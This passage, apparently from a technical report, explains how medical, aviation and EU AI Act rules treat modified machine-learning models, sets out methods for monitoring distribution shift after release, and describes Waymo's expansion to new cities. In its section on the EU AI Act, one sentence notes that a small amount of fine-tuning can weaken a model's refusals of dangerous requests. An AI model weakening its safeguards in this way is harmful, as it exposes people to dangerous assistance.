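In December 2022, Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits this plan with its device, stating which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

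FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, asks for the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every site will get the same version.
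- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and install each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of its devices.

### What the protocol has to settle

The protocol has four components, and each corresponds to a problem from earlier in the process of adaptation.

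1. Data management covers which patients the maker will include, how experts will establish each diagnosis, and how the maker will keep test cases away from its developers.
2. Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger a change, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.
3. Performance evaluation covers the measures, pass marks and statistical tests. If a modified model fails, the maker has to record the failure and leave the model uninstalled. It may test again if the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
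4. Update procedures cover how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version.

The maker has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points in sensitivity. Five updates could then reduce sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, even though each one passed. A comparison with the original would stop this at the second update.

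Similarly, a competitor that wants 510(k) clearance by comparing its own device with one that has a plan must use the version of that device from before any changes under the plan. It can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable: better performance on the same kind of input, new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and some changes in use, such as better performance in a particular group of patients. It recommends that manufacturers propose only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

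### Adapting to a single hospital

The FDA allows plans that adapt a device differently at different sites if the maker explains which local conditions justify the changes. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, tests it according to the plan and installs it only at the relevant sites. The maker also updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and for how common the condition is, and needs no new submission for the change.

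In a second version of the example, the maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer in each case) from the one specified in the plan. The maker therefore has to make a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. A hospital whose radiologists define pneumonia differently could cause the same problem.

The FDA's general advice is that test data should usually come from several sites that supplied no training data. This is a good test of whether one model works in many places, but it fits local adaptation poorly, because a model adapted to one hospital has to work on that hospital's patients. The natural substitute is to test the model on patients from the same hospital whose data were not used to adapt it, and the maker would need to justify this in its plan.

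The first well-known device with a change control plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It guides medical staff in moving the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. In its January 2021 action plan for AI devices, the FDA highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan for future modifications. This example shows that the FDA will authorise such a plan, but not that a model adapted to one hospital under a plan works well there.

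According to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the number of plans rose sharply in 2024, mainly for heart and radiology devices. An authorised plan gives a maker permission to change its device, but the count does not show how many makers have done so or whether the changes helped patients.

The approach is spreading to other products and countries. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general among its priorities. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes new guidance from an international forum of device regulators, meant to bring countries' software rules closer together.

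### Plans for models that keep learning

The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically. It suggests that makers set limits on the updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. None of the six examples in the guidance is a device that retrains itself, so they don't show which limits the FDA would accept.

Test-time adaptation fits the protocol poorly because it updates the model without labels, which are needed to check each new version against a pass mark. The maker would have to submit tests of the update rule instead.

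A system that resets its weights after every case may be easier to authorise. If its answers are repeatable, the maker could present the source weights and the update rule as one fixed product, without a plan for each temporary change in the weights. This is a reasonable reading of the guidance, but the FDA has not stated it.

### The invented hospital's options

The FDA's examples suggest how it might treat the adaptations the invented hospital could want, but the agency would decide a real case on the device's own risks and evidence.

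| Change | Could an authorised plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Correct the scores for a higher rate of illness | Probably, if the plan gives the formula and says how the maker will estimate the rate and check for other shifts |
| Move the cut-off | Probably, within a stated range and with local tests of sensitivity and false alarms |
| Retrain for the new scanner | Yes, if the plan includes new X-ray machines and the model passes the tests |
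| Retrain to match the local radiologists' definition of pneumonia | Only if the plan already allows for that reference standard and the intended use stays the same |
| Update the model automatically on incoming films | Possibly, but the maker should discuss the limits with the FDA first |
| Detect collapsed lungs as well as pneumonia | No, this needs a new submission |
| Include children when the approval covers only adults | No, this needs a new submission |

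The scanner is the closest match to an example in the guidance. In that example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the maker plans to retrain it for higher sensitivity and to extend it to additional X-ray machines. The maker has to show that performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. It has to make a new submission if it also trains the software to find collapsed lungs, even though the new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one.

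Suppose the invented classifier's plan covers new scanners and requires, with 95% confidence, a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.15. The maker retrains the model on some of the hospital's films, then tests it once on 1,500 films from other patients, 300 of them ill. The model finds 270 of the 300, above the pass mark of 266. It wrongly flags 120 of the 1,200 healthy patients, which gives an upper bound of about 0.12. The model meets both requirements, so the maker can update the labelling, record its work and install the model. The unadapted model, with a false-positive rate of 0.20, would have wrongly flagged about 240 healthy patients and failed.

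If the maker has no plan, it has to decide under the FDA's ordinary rules whether the retraining needs a new submission, which it probably does. It is then sensible to include a plan in that submission, so that the next hospital with a new scanner does not require another submission.

Much of this depends on the manufacturer. A hospital can pay radiologists to label films and can ask the manufacturer to adapt the model, but the FDA wrote its guidance for manufacturers, who hold the authorisation and the plan. A hospital that changes the weights itself has no authorised plan to rely on.

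### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design of an aircraft, including its software. Under Part 21, the EU regulation on aircraft certification, every change to a certified design needs approval. Major changes generally need approval from EASA, while companies with the right authorisation can approve minor ones themselves.

EASA wrote its guidance on this distinction for conventional software. The guidance treats a change to the code of the most critical software as major, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range that the maker has already verified. That exception works for a single setting, such as the delay before a warning sounds, but it is poorly suited to a network with millions of weights, because nobody can verify every combination of their values. European aviation therefore has no close equivalent of the FDA's plans for retrained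 models.

EASA has developed the concept of learning assurance for learned components. It covers the planned work that shows that the maker has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. The maker has to define an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component itself, as in the take-off example, and then show that the training and test data cover it.

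EASA's approach makes the environment part of the evidence, which an FDA clearance often does not. If a maker has gathered evidence for a camera system that finds runways in daylight, using it at night would require the maker to extend the operational design domain (ODD), collect night images and repeat the affected work, even if the model's weights stayed the same. EASA's concept papers cover models that the maker trains and freezes before approval, so they don't provide a way to approve a model that learns in flight.

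In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them as part of a team, including models trained with or without labels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

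Engineers also need a detailed standard that they can follow. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, have been working on one together since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in SAE's numbering and ED-324 in EUROCAE's. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft with narrow limits:

- It covers only supervised learning that takes place before use. Online learning is excluded.
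- It covers components only up to development assurance level C. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level C corresponds to a major failure, such as one that greatly increases the crew's workload.
- It treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit. A maker that adjusts a new camera's images to resemble the old camera's would therefore be changing the unit, even with the same weights.
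- It treats a model in service as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

The last two points leave little room to adapt a model informally at an airport or airline. Because the standard is capped at level C, makers cannot use it for the most safety-critical tasks, however good their test results.

The standard is late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target date for the examples of how to apply it has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Until the standard appears, a maker has to agree with the regulator on how to show that a learned component is safe.

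### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop the systems and sell them under their own names. Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, diagnostic software is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, and that law generally does.

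Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on sale is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

A provider whose first assessment described a plan to retrain its classifier for new scanners can therefore argue that the retraining is not substantial. An unplanned change isn't substantial either if the system remains compliant and its purpose stays the same, but the provider needs test results to show this.

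Article 43(4) has a separate rule for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the article itself gives less detail about what a plan must contain.

Article 15 adds a duty to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if doctors tend to write "pneumonia" whenever the classifier flags a film, and the classifier later learns from their notes, its false alarms will be labelled as correct in its training data.

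Article 25 matters most to a hospital that wants to adapt a model itself. Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The original provider no longer has those duties for the modified system, but it normally has to supply information and help. If the invented hospital were in the EU and fine-tuned the classifier in a way the maker had not planned, it could become responsible for the conformity assessment.

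The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so retraining an old model could bring it under the Act. Medical AI systems already have to comply with EU medical-device law, which has its own rules on changes.

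In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the EU AI Act that already covers aircraft. For products in that part, the Act's requirements take effect through each industry's own laws, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. These duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may take on these duties for the changes it makes.

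In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company as a provider of a model it has modified if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models.

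Medical fine-tuning falls far below this. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens of medical text needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

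The amount of computing is easy to check but a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. The company may still have duties under other parts of the Act. If it turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk diagnostic system, it becomes the provider of that system, however little computing it used.

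### What an approval means for one hospital

Critics of product approval point out that good results elsewhere are weak evidence of how a product will perform in a particular hospital. Basar and colleagues found differences between four hospitals that support this. In a 2020 article cited in the FDA guidance, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should look at the whole system in which doctors use an AI device, because the device's effects depend on people and procedures as well as the software.

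The usual reply is that no regulator can test every device at every hospital. Authorisation excludes products that fail under the conditions their makers tested, and leaves the hospital to check the product under its own conditions. This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if the hospital runs that check. FDA clearance does not by itself require each hospital to run an acceptance test, and many hospitals may lack the staff to label 1,500 films. Makers could share this work by offering a local test as part of installation.

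Change control plans attract two opposite complaints. One is that they are too loose, because the FDA approves a testing method before anyone knows the results. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether changes made under a plan were adequate, even when the maker later submits the device for another reason. A faulty retrained model could therefore reach patients before anyone outside the company has examined its test results.

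Defenders can answer that the maker must produce the same evidence as for a new submission, keep it on record and meet pass marks fixed in advance. That is a good answer if the pass marks are demanding, but a requirement that results be "statistically equivalent" can be a weak test. Suppose a model finds 45 of 50 ill patients on the old scanner and 42 of 50 on the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but sensitivity could easily have fallen by 10 points or more. A plan should state the largest acceptable loss and require enough patients to rule out a larger one.

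The other complaint is that plans are too narrow to help with the shifts that matter most. A maker has to describe each change in advance, but hospitals often discover problems that nobody expected, such as the reversed emergency films at Mount Sinai. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. The FDA replies that it can judge only changes specific enough to test. For some changes to a plan, it also offers a shorter 510(k) review that focuses on what is new.

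For domain adaptation, the narrowness seems justified in most cases. A plan can cover a new make of scanner or a different rate of illness, because both are easy to foresee. An unforeseen shift may have introduced a hazard that nobody has analysed, so another review is useful even though it delays the repair.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, whose answers are harder to test in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own version of it.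 The discussion paper is open for comment until 19 October and does not change the current rules.

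## Monitoring after release

An acceptance test measures one model at one hospital over one period. The hospital may later buy another scanner or admit different patients, and the model can also change if it continues to adapt during use. Monitoring therefore has to catch departures from the approved conditions, falling accuracy, and harm caused by the adaptation.

Many shifts do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if

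Rₜ(f) > Rₛ(f) + ε,

where ε is the largest increase in risk that the user will tolerate. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn over them, and digits moved sideways or up and down. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 percentage points, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. Staff can't reliably tell a harmful shift from a harmless one by looking at the images.

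### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares each case with the operational design domain (ODD). The German Aerospace Center tested one on a person detector meant to stop an air taxi from landing on someone. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees, and marked areas of one airfield. The software handled each image as follows:

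1. It compared the drone's height, speed, tilt and position with the limits. To get the height above ground, it subtracted the terrain's elevation on a map from the altitude given by satellite navigation.
2. It measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a substitute for contrast) and amount of edges, and compared them with fixed limits and with the training images.
3. It marked the detector's answer as trustworthy only if the image passed both checks.

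The team made 12 flights, half of them deliberately outside the limits for height, speed or tilt. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were real mannequins, and recall is the share of mannequins detected.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

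The size of the improvement depends on how many flights the team planned outside the limits. A pilot has good reason to distrust the detector outside the ODD, but can't rely on it completely inside the ODD either, because it missed 13% of the mannequins there.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as before, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A cut-off between these values would have caught every blurred image, although the evidence comes from a single simulated fault. Nobody can be sure in advance which measure will reveal a fault, so it makes sense to monitor several.

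Stricter cut-offs exclude more bad images but leave the pilot without the detector more often. In this design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can abort the landing. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether the monitor could stop a landing by itself.

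The invented hospital could check each film's scanner model, patient age and image properties in the same way. This would catch a new scanner on its first day, but it would miss a change in anything the ODD leaves out or in what radiologists call pneumonia.

### Looking for failure without labels

A model can also fail inside its ODD, and diagnoses may take weeks to arrive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M, based on disagreement between models. Models that do well on the source data mostly agree about familiar films. On unfamiliar films they may give different answers, and whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong. D3M works in three steps:

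1. Train the classifier with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over scores for each film. The average gives the model's answer, and random draws from the distribution give alternative answers.
2. Take a sample of, say, 50 source films that the model did not train on. Draw many sets of alternative answers and record the highest share of films on which any set disagrees with the model. Repeat this with many samples to build a list of maximum disagreement rates.
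3. In use, calculate the same rate for 50 new films. Raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the rates on the list.

The hospital needs only the model and the list, so the source films can stay where they are. The table shows how often D3M detected a known loss of accuracy with an allowed false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

| Target data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
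| New photographs of familiar objects | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results were erratic, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs at 50 cases. An earlier method, Detectron, did better on the heart disease data (82%) and on the photographs (83%), but it requires the source data and fine-tunes models during monitoring.

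Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a harmless shift. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using hospital records from before 2018. Its performance barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with more and more patients of other ages, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

An idealised version of D3M has a proven guarantee for two classes and no concept shift. Its false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the source training set grows. Given enough new cases, it is likely to detect a harmful shift if the maximum disagreement is higher at the target than at the source. Otherwise, the chance of detection remains about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive. A more accurate source model makes this failure less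 likely. The working version uses random draws instead of searching every suitable model, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

The false-alarm rate also applies to each check separately. A hospital that ran D3M every week at the 10% level would get about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Labels do eventually arrive at many hospitals, from later scans and discharge diagnoses or because radiologists label a random sample. The hospital could then use an ordinary test at the 5% level every day to check whether the error rate has risen. If nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is

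1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Tests that reuse earlier labels are not independent, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, it still soon exceeded the intended level.

The hospital could make each test stricter. One valid scheme divides the 5% among the tests in proportion to 1/i², where i is the test's number. The 20th test then has a threshold of about 0.00008. This scheme limits false alarms but doesn't account for the overlap between the tests, so it takes longer than necessary to detect a real failure.

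### Testing accuracy as labels arrive

A sequential test allows for repeated checks from the start. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 15%. Each labelled film multiplies the gambler's money by 1.67 if the model was wrong and by 0.88 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is

0.15 × 1.67 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1.00,

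so the gambler has no advantage. As in Choi's test of the label-shift correction, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5% (a result called Ville's inequality), so the hospital can raise an alarm as soon as that happens.

If the error rate rises to 25%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 90 labelled films. If it rises only to 18%, the money tends to shrink, because the bets are too large for such a small advantage. Better methods adjust the bets as results arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such methods to calculate bounds on the error rate:

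1. Use labelled source cases to calculate an upper bound U on the source error.
2. After each new label, or each batch of labels, calculate a lower bound L on the model's average error in use so far.
3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

The lower bounds are calculated so that the chance that any of them ever exceeds the true average is at most, say, 2.5%. If U also has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the error rate can change in any way over time.

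The average error rate since release is slow to reflect a later rise in errors. Suppose the model has a 10% error rate on its first 1,000 labelled films and a 25% error rate from then on. The average takes another 500 films to reach 15%, even before any allowance for chance. The hospital can react faster by starting a new test with every film, but if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the guarantee weakens to false alarms being at least 1/δ films apart on average. At 5% that is just 20 films, so each test would have to be much stricter. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the shift is more harmful.

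The hospital also needs labels for a random sample of unflagged films, because doctors who follow up only the flagged patients will find the false positives but few of the missed cases. It should test sensitivity separately from the overall error rate, because if 20% of patients are ill, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises that rate by only 2 percentage points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this kind of monitoring, aiming to reduce the number of labels needed while still controlling false alarms from the monitor.

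### Models that adapt in use

Test-time adaptation makes monitoring harder because the model keeps changing, usually without any labels. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the sequential test to this situation. They compare the average error of all the versions used so far with the original model's error at the source. In place of labels, they use the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest class probability:

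1. Store 1,000 labelled source cases, and find the uncertainty threshold that best separates the original model's wrong answers from its right ones.
2. After each update, find a new threshold by running the new version on the stored cases. This is necessary because methods such as TENT lower the uncertainty even when the answers don't improve.
3. Take the share of incoming cases above the threshold, and subtract the share of source cases that were above it although the original model was right.
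4. Treat the result as a minimum for the error rate. Lower it to allow for chance, and raise an alarm if it still exceeds the upper bound on the source error plus ε.

If 30% of incoming cases are above the threshold and 8% of source cases were above it but right, the estimated error rate is at least 22%. This assumes that uncertain but correct answers have not become much more common. Only labels can show whether this is true, and if it isn't, the monitor may raise false alarms. Confident mistakes cause the opposite problem, as they do for ATC, because they leave the estimated minimum far below the true error rate.

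In tests with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images where the model's error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On very noisy photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. Schirmer and colleagues also made TENT collapse by setting its learning rate too high. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

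These tests allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted fewer false alarms would detect real problems later. The monitor also failed to detect severe shifts when the adaptation method changed only the last layer. For those methods, Schirmer and colleagues got better results when the monitor used the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's reference point instead of uncertainty.

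An alarm doesn't show whether the adaptation or the environment caused the problem. To find out, the hospital can run the approved model on the same cases and compare it with the adapted model on a labelled sample. If the approved model does better, the adaptation is doing harm. If both do badly, the environment has probably changed.

### Responding to an alarm

Nguyen and colleagues list several responses to an alarm, including a closer audit, retraining and adaptation, but do not rank them. It is sensible to check for mistakes in data handling first, and then to begin with the response that needs the least new evidence.

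| Response | When it fits | What the hospital needs to have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | The problem affects cases that staff can recognise in advance | Each case's scanner, patient group and monitor readings; labelled results for each group |
| Return to the approved model | The adaptation caused the harm, and the approved model is safe enough at this site | The approved weights, normalisation statistics, cut-off and image-processing software; its local test results |
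| Adapt again | The change is lasting and the hospital understands its cause | Recent films and diagnoses; source data, if available; training code and settings; labelled films set aside for testing |

The quickest response is to restrict use, for example to films from fixed machines. A harmless shift outside the operational design domain (ODD) also calls for a restriction, because the approval doesn't cover the new conditions even if accuracy is unchanged. The maker may then only need to gather evidence and extend the ODD. A harmful shift inside the ODD is more urgent because patients are already at risk.

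Rollback, or returning to the approved model, is safe only if that model works acceptably at the site. If the invented hospital's scanner is the cause, the approved model wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients, and rolling back would undo the repair. The hospital should decide before release whether it could tolerate that error rate for a few weeks. If not, its fallback is for radiologists to work without the classifier. To check that a rollback has worked, staff can run a fixed set of films and compare the scores with those recorded at approval.

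If the hospital has recorded which version of the model assessed each film, radiologists can also reread films from the period when the model was failing. Under European aviation guidance, makers should similarly provide a way to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards.

Adapting again takes longest because the new version needs its own acceptance test on new films and sometimes a regulator's permission. The monitor also needs a new baseline from that test, but the highest acceptable error rate should stay the same, so that small increases in error can't add up over several versions without raising an alarm.

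## Driverless cars entering new cities

When a driverless taxi company opens in another city, it has to go through most of the steps described so far: find out what is different there, check that its software works there, get permission and watch for failures. The main example here is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Its cars rely on learned models to recognise other road users, and an experiment from 2020 shows how badly such a model can perform in a new place.

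### German cars and American cars

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied models that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. They trained one such model on the KITTI dataset, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather, and tested it on scenes that Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the total volume the two boxes covered.

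The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false detections. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's scenes, the German-trained detector scored 11.9, while the same type of detector trained on Waymo's scenes scored 85.3.

In most of the lost detections, the detector had found the car but drawn a box of the wrong size. Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI and found that those trained elsewhere did about as well as those trained on KITTI when the required overlap was lowered to 40%. Lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so a detector has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data. Germany's best-selling car was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf, while America's was a Ford pickup more than five metres long.

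Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector draws a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.6 metres inside it. The overlap is 11.5/18 = 64%, so the detection counts as wrong. The problem resembles label shift because large vehicles have become more common, so the same view of a rear bumper is now more likely to belong to one.

The researchers tried three corrections, in both directions.

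| Correction | Needed from the target | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | Average car size | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the cars in the source data, then fine-tune on them | Average car size | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tune on target scenes | 10 labelled scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Train on the target from the start | Full labelled collection | 85.3 | 82.5 |

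Changing the predicted boxes directly could make the results worse, because the detector had already partly adjusted to the new sizes, so the correction overshot. Wang and colleagues got much better results by resizing the objects in the source data. They enlarged or shrank each labelled box by the average size difference between the two datasets, stretched the lidar points inside it to fit, and fine-tuned the detector on the altered scenes. On the move from KITTI to Waymo, this recovered 56% of the lost score without training on any labelled target scenes. Using ten labelled target scenes recovered 80%.

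The main experiments took the average car sizes from the target's own labels, though a company could estimate them from sales or registration records. Differences other than car size also mattered. On a collection from Boston and Singapore, recorded with a sparser lidar, resizing raised the KITTI detector's score only from 13.3 to 23.9, compared with 38.1 for a detector trained there. Since the sensors changed along with the places, the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from geography alone. The scores also come from research detectors of 2020, trained on a few thousand scenes, and don't measure how well a present-day robotaxi performs in a new city. The researchers' approach of identifying the detector's errors before choosing a correction still applies to newer systems.

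### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo avoids part of this problem by taking its own sensors with it. It usually enters a city in stages:

1. Staff drive the cars by hand to map the streets and record local conditions.
2. The software drives while a trained specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.
3. The cars drive without a specialist, carrying only Waymo employees.
4. Members of the public can ride, often in a small area at first.

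Each stage removes a protection, so evidence from the previous stage has to justify removing it. The specialist's takeovers are useful evidence, but after a takeover engineers can't see what the software would have done next and have to estimate it by simulation.

Waymo first opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and a limited service started in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

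Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's preparation for snow. Waymo says it is building one system for all conditions, so that the same software can drive in foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. This is closer to domain generalisation than to adapting a separate model for each city. But if Waymo trains the next version of a shared model on data from Denver, that version will also drive in Phoenix, where the existing test results came from the previous version.

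To prepare for winter conditions, Waymo first drove tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It then developed software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that slows the car and brakes differently when the tyres lose grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

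Waymo validates its cars through road driving, closed tracks and simulation. On a track, engineers can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. In simulation, they can repeat events too rare to wait for, such as the once-in-a-century snowfall that New Orleans had in early 2025. Finally, Waymo expands the service, with rules on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

Tens of thousands of miles can teach a model what snow looks like, but they are far too few to measure its crash rate. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, so they would average only 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. The case that the cars are safe in snow therefore depends mainly on the track tests and simulations, and on how realistic they are.

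Waymo has published more about its safety review process than about the criteria for passing it. The snow post refers to a Safety Framework that must validate the technology before the service expands, but gives no required mileage, failure rate or test score. In 2020, Webb and colleagues at Waymo wrote that the company reviews the results of all its safety methods for each operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of use, and combines them with engineering judgment. Outsiders can see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers, but can't check whether a particular city met the standard.

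### Floods and roadworks

In a recall report published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, Waymo described a failure on 20 April 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). An empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away, injuring no one.

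The detector recognised the flood, but the system then made the wrong decision about what to do next. A test that measured only how many floods the model recognised would have counted this as a success. This is one reason a safety case has to cover the whole system as well as its learned components.

On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. They all used the same driving system, so the defect that appeared in San Antonio was also present in the cars elsewhere.

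As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. It did not teach the software to stop for floods. This is the "restrict use" response to an alarm, applied to a whole fleet, and it works only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

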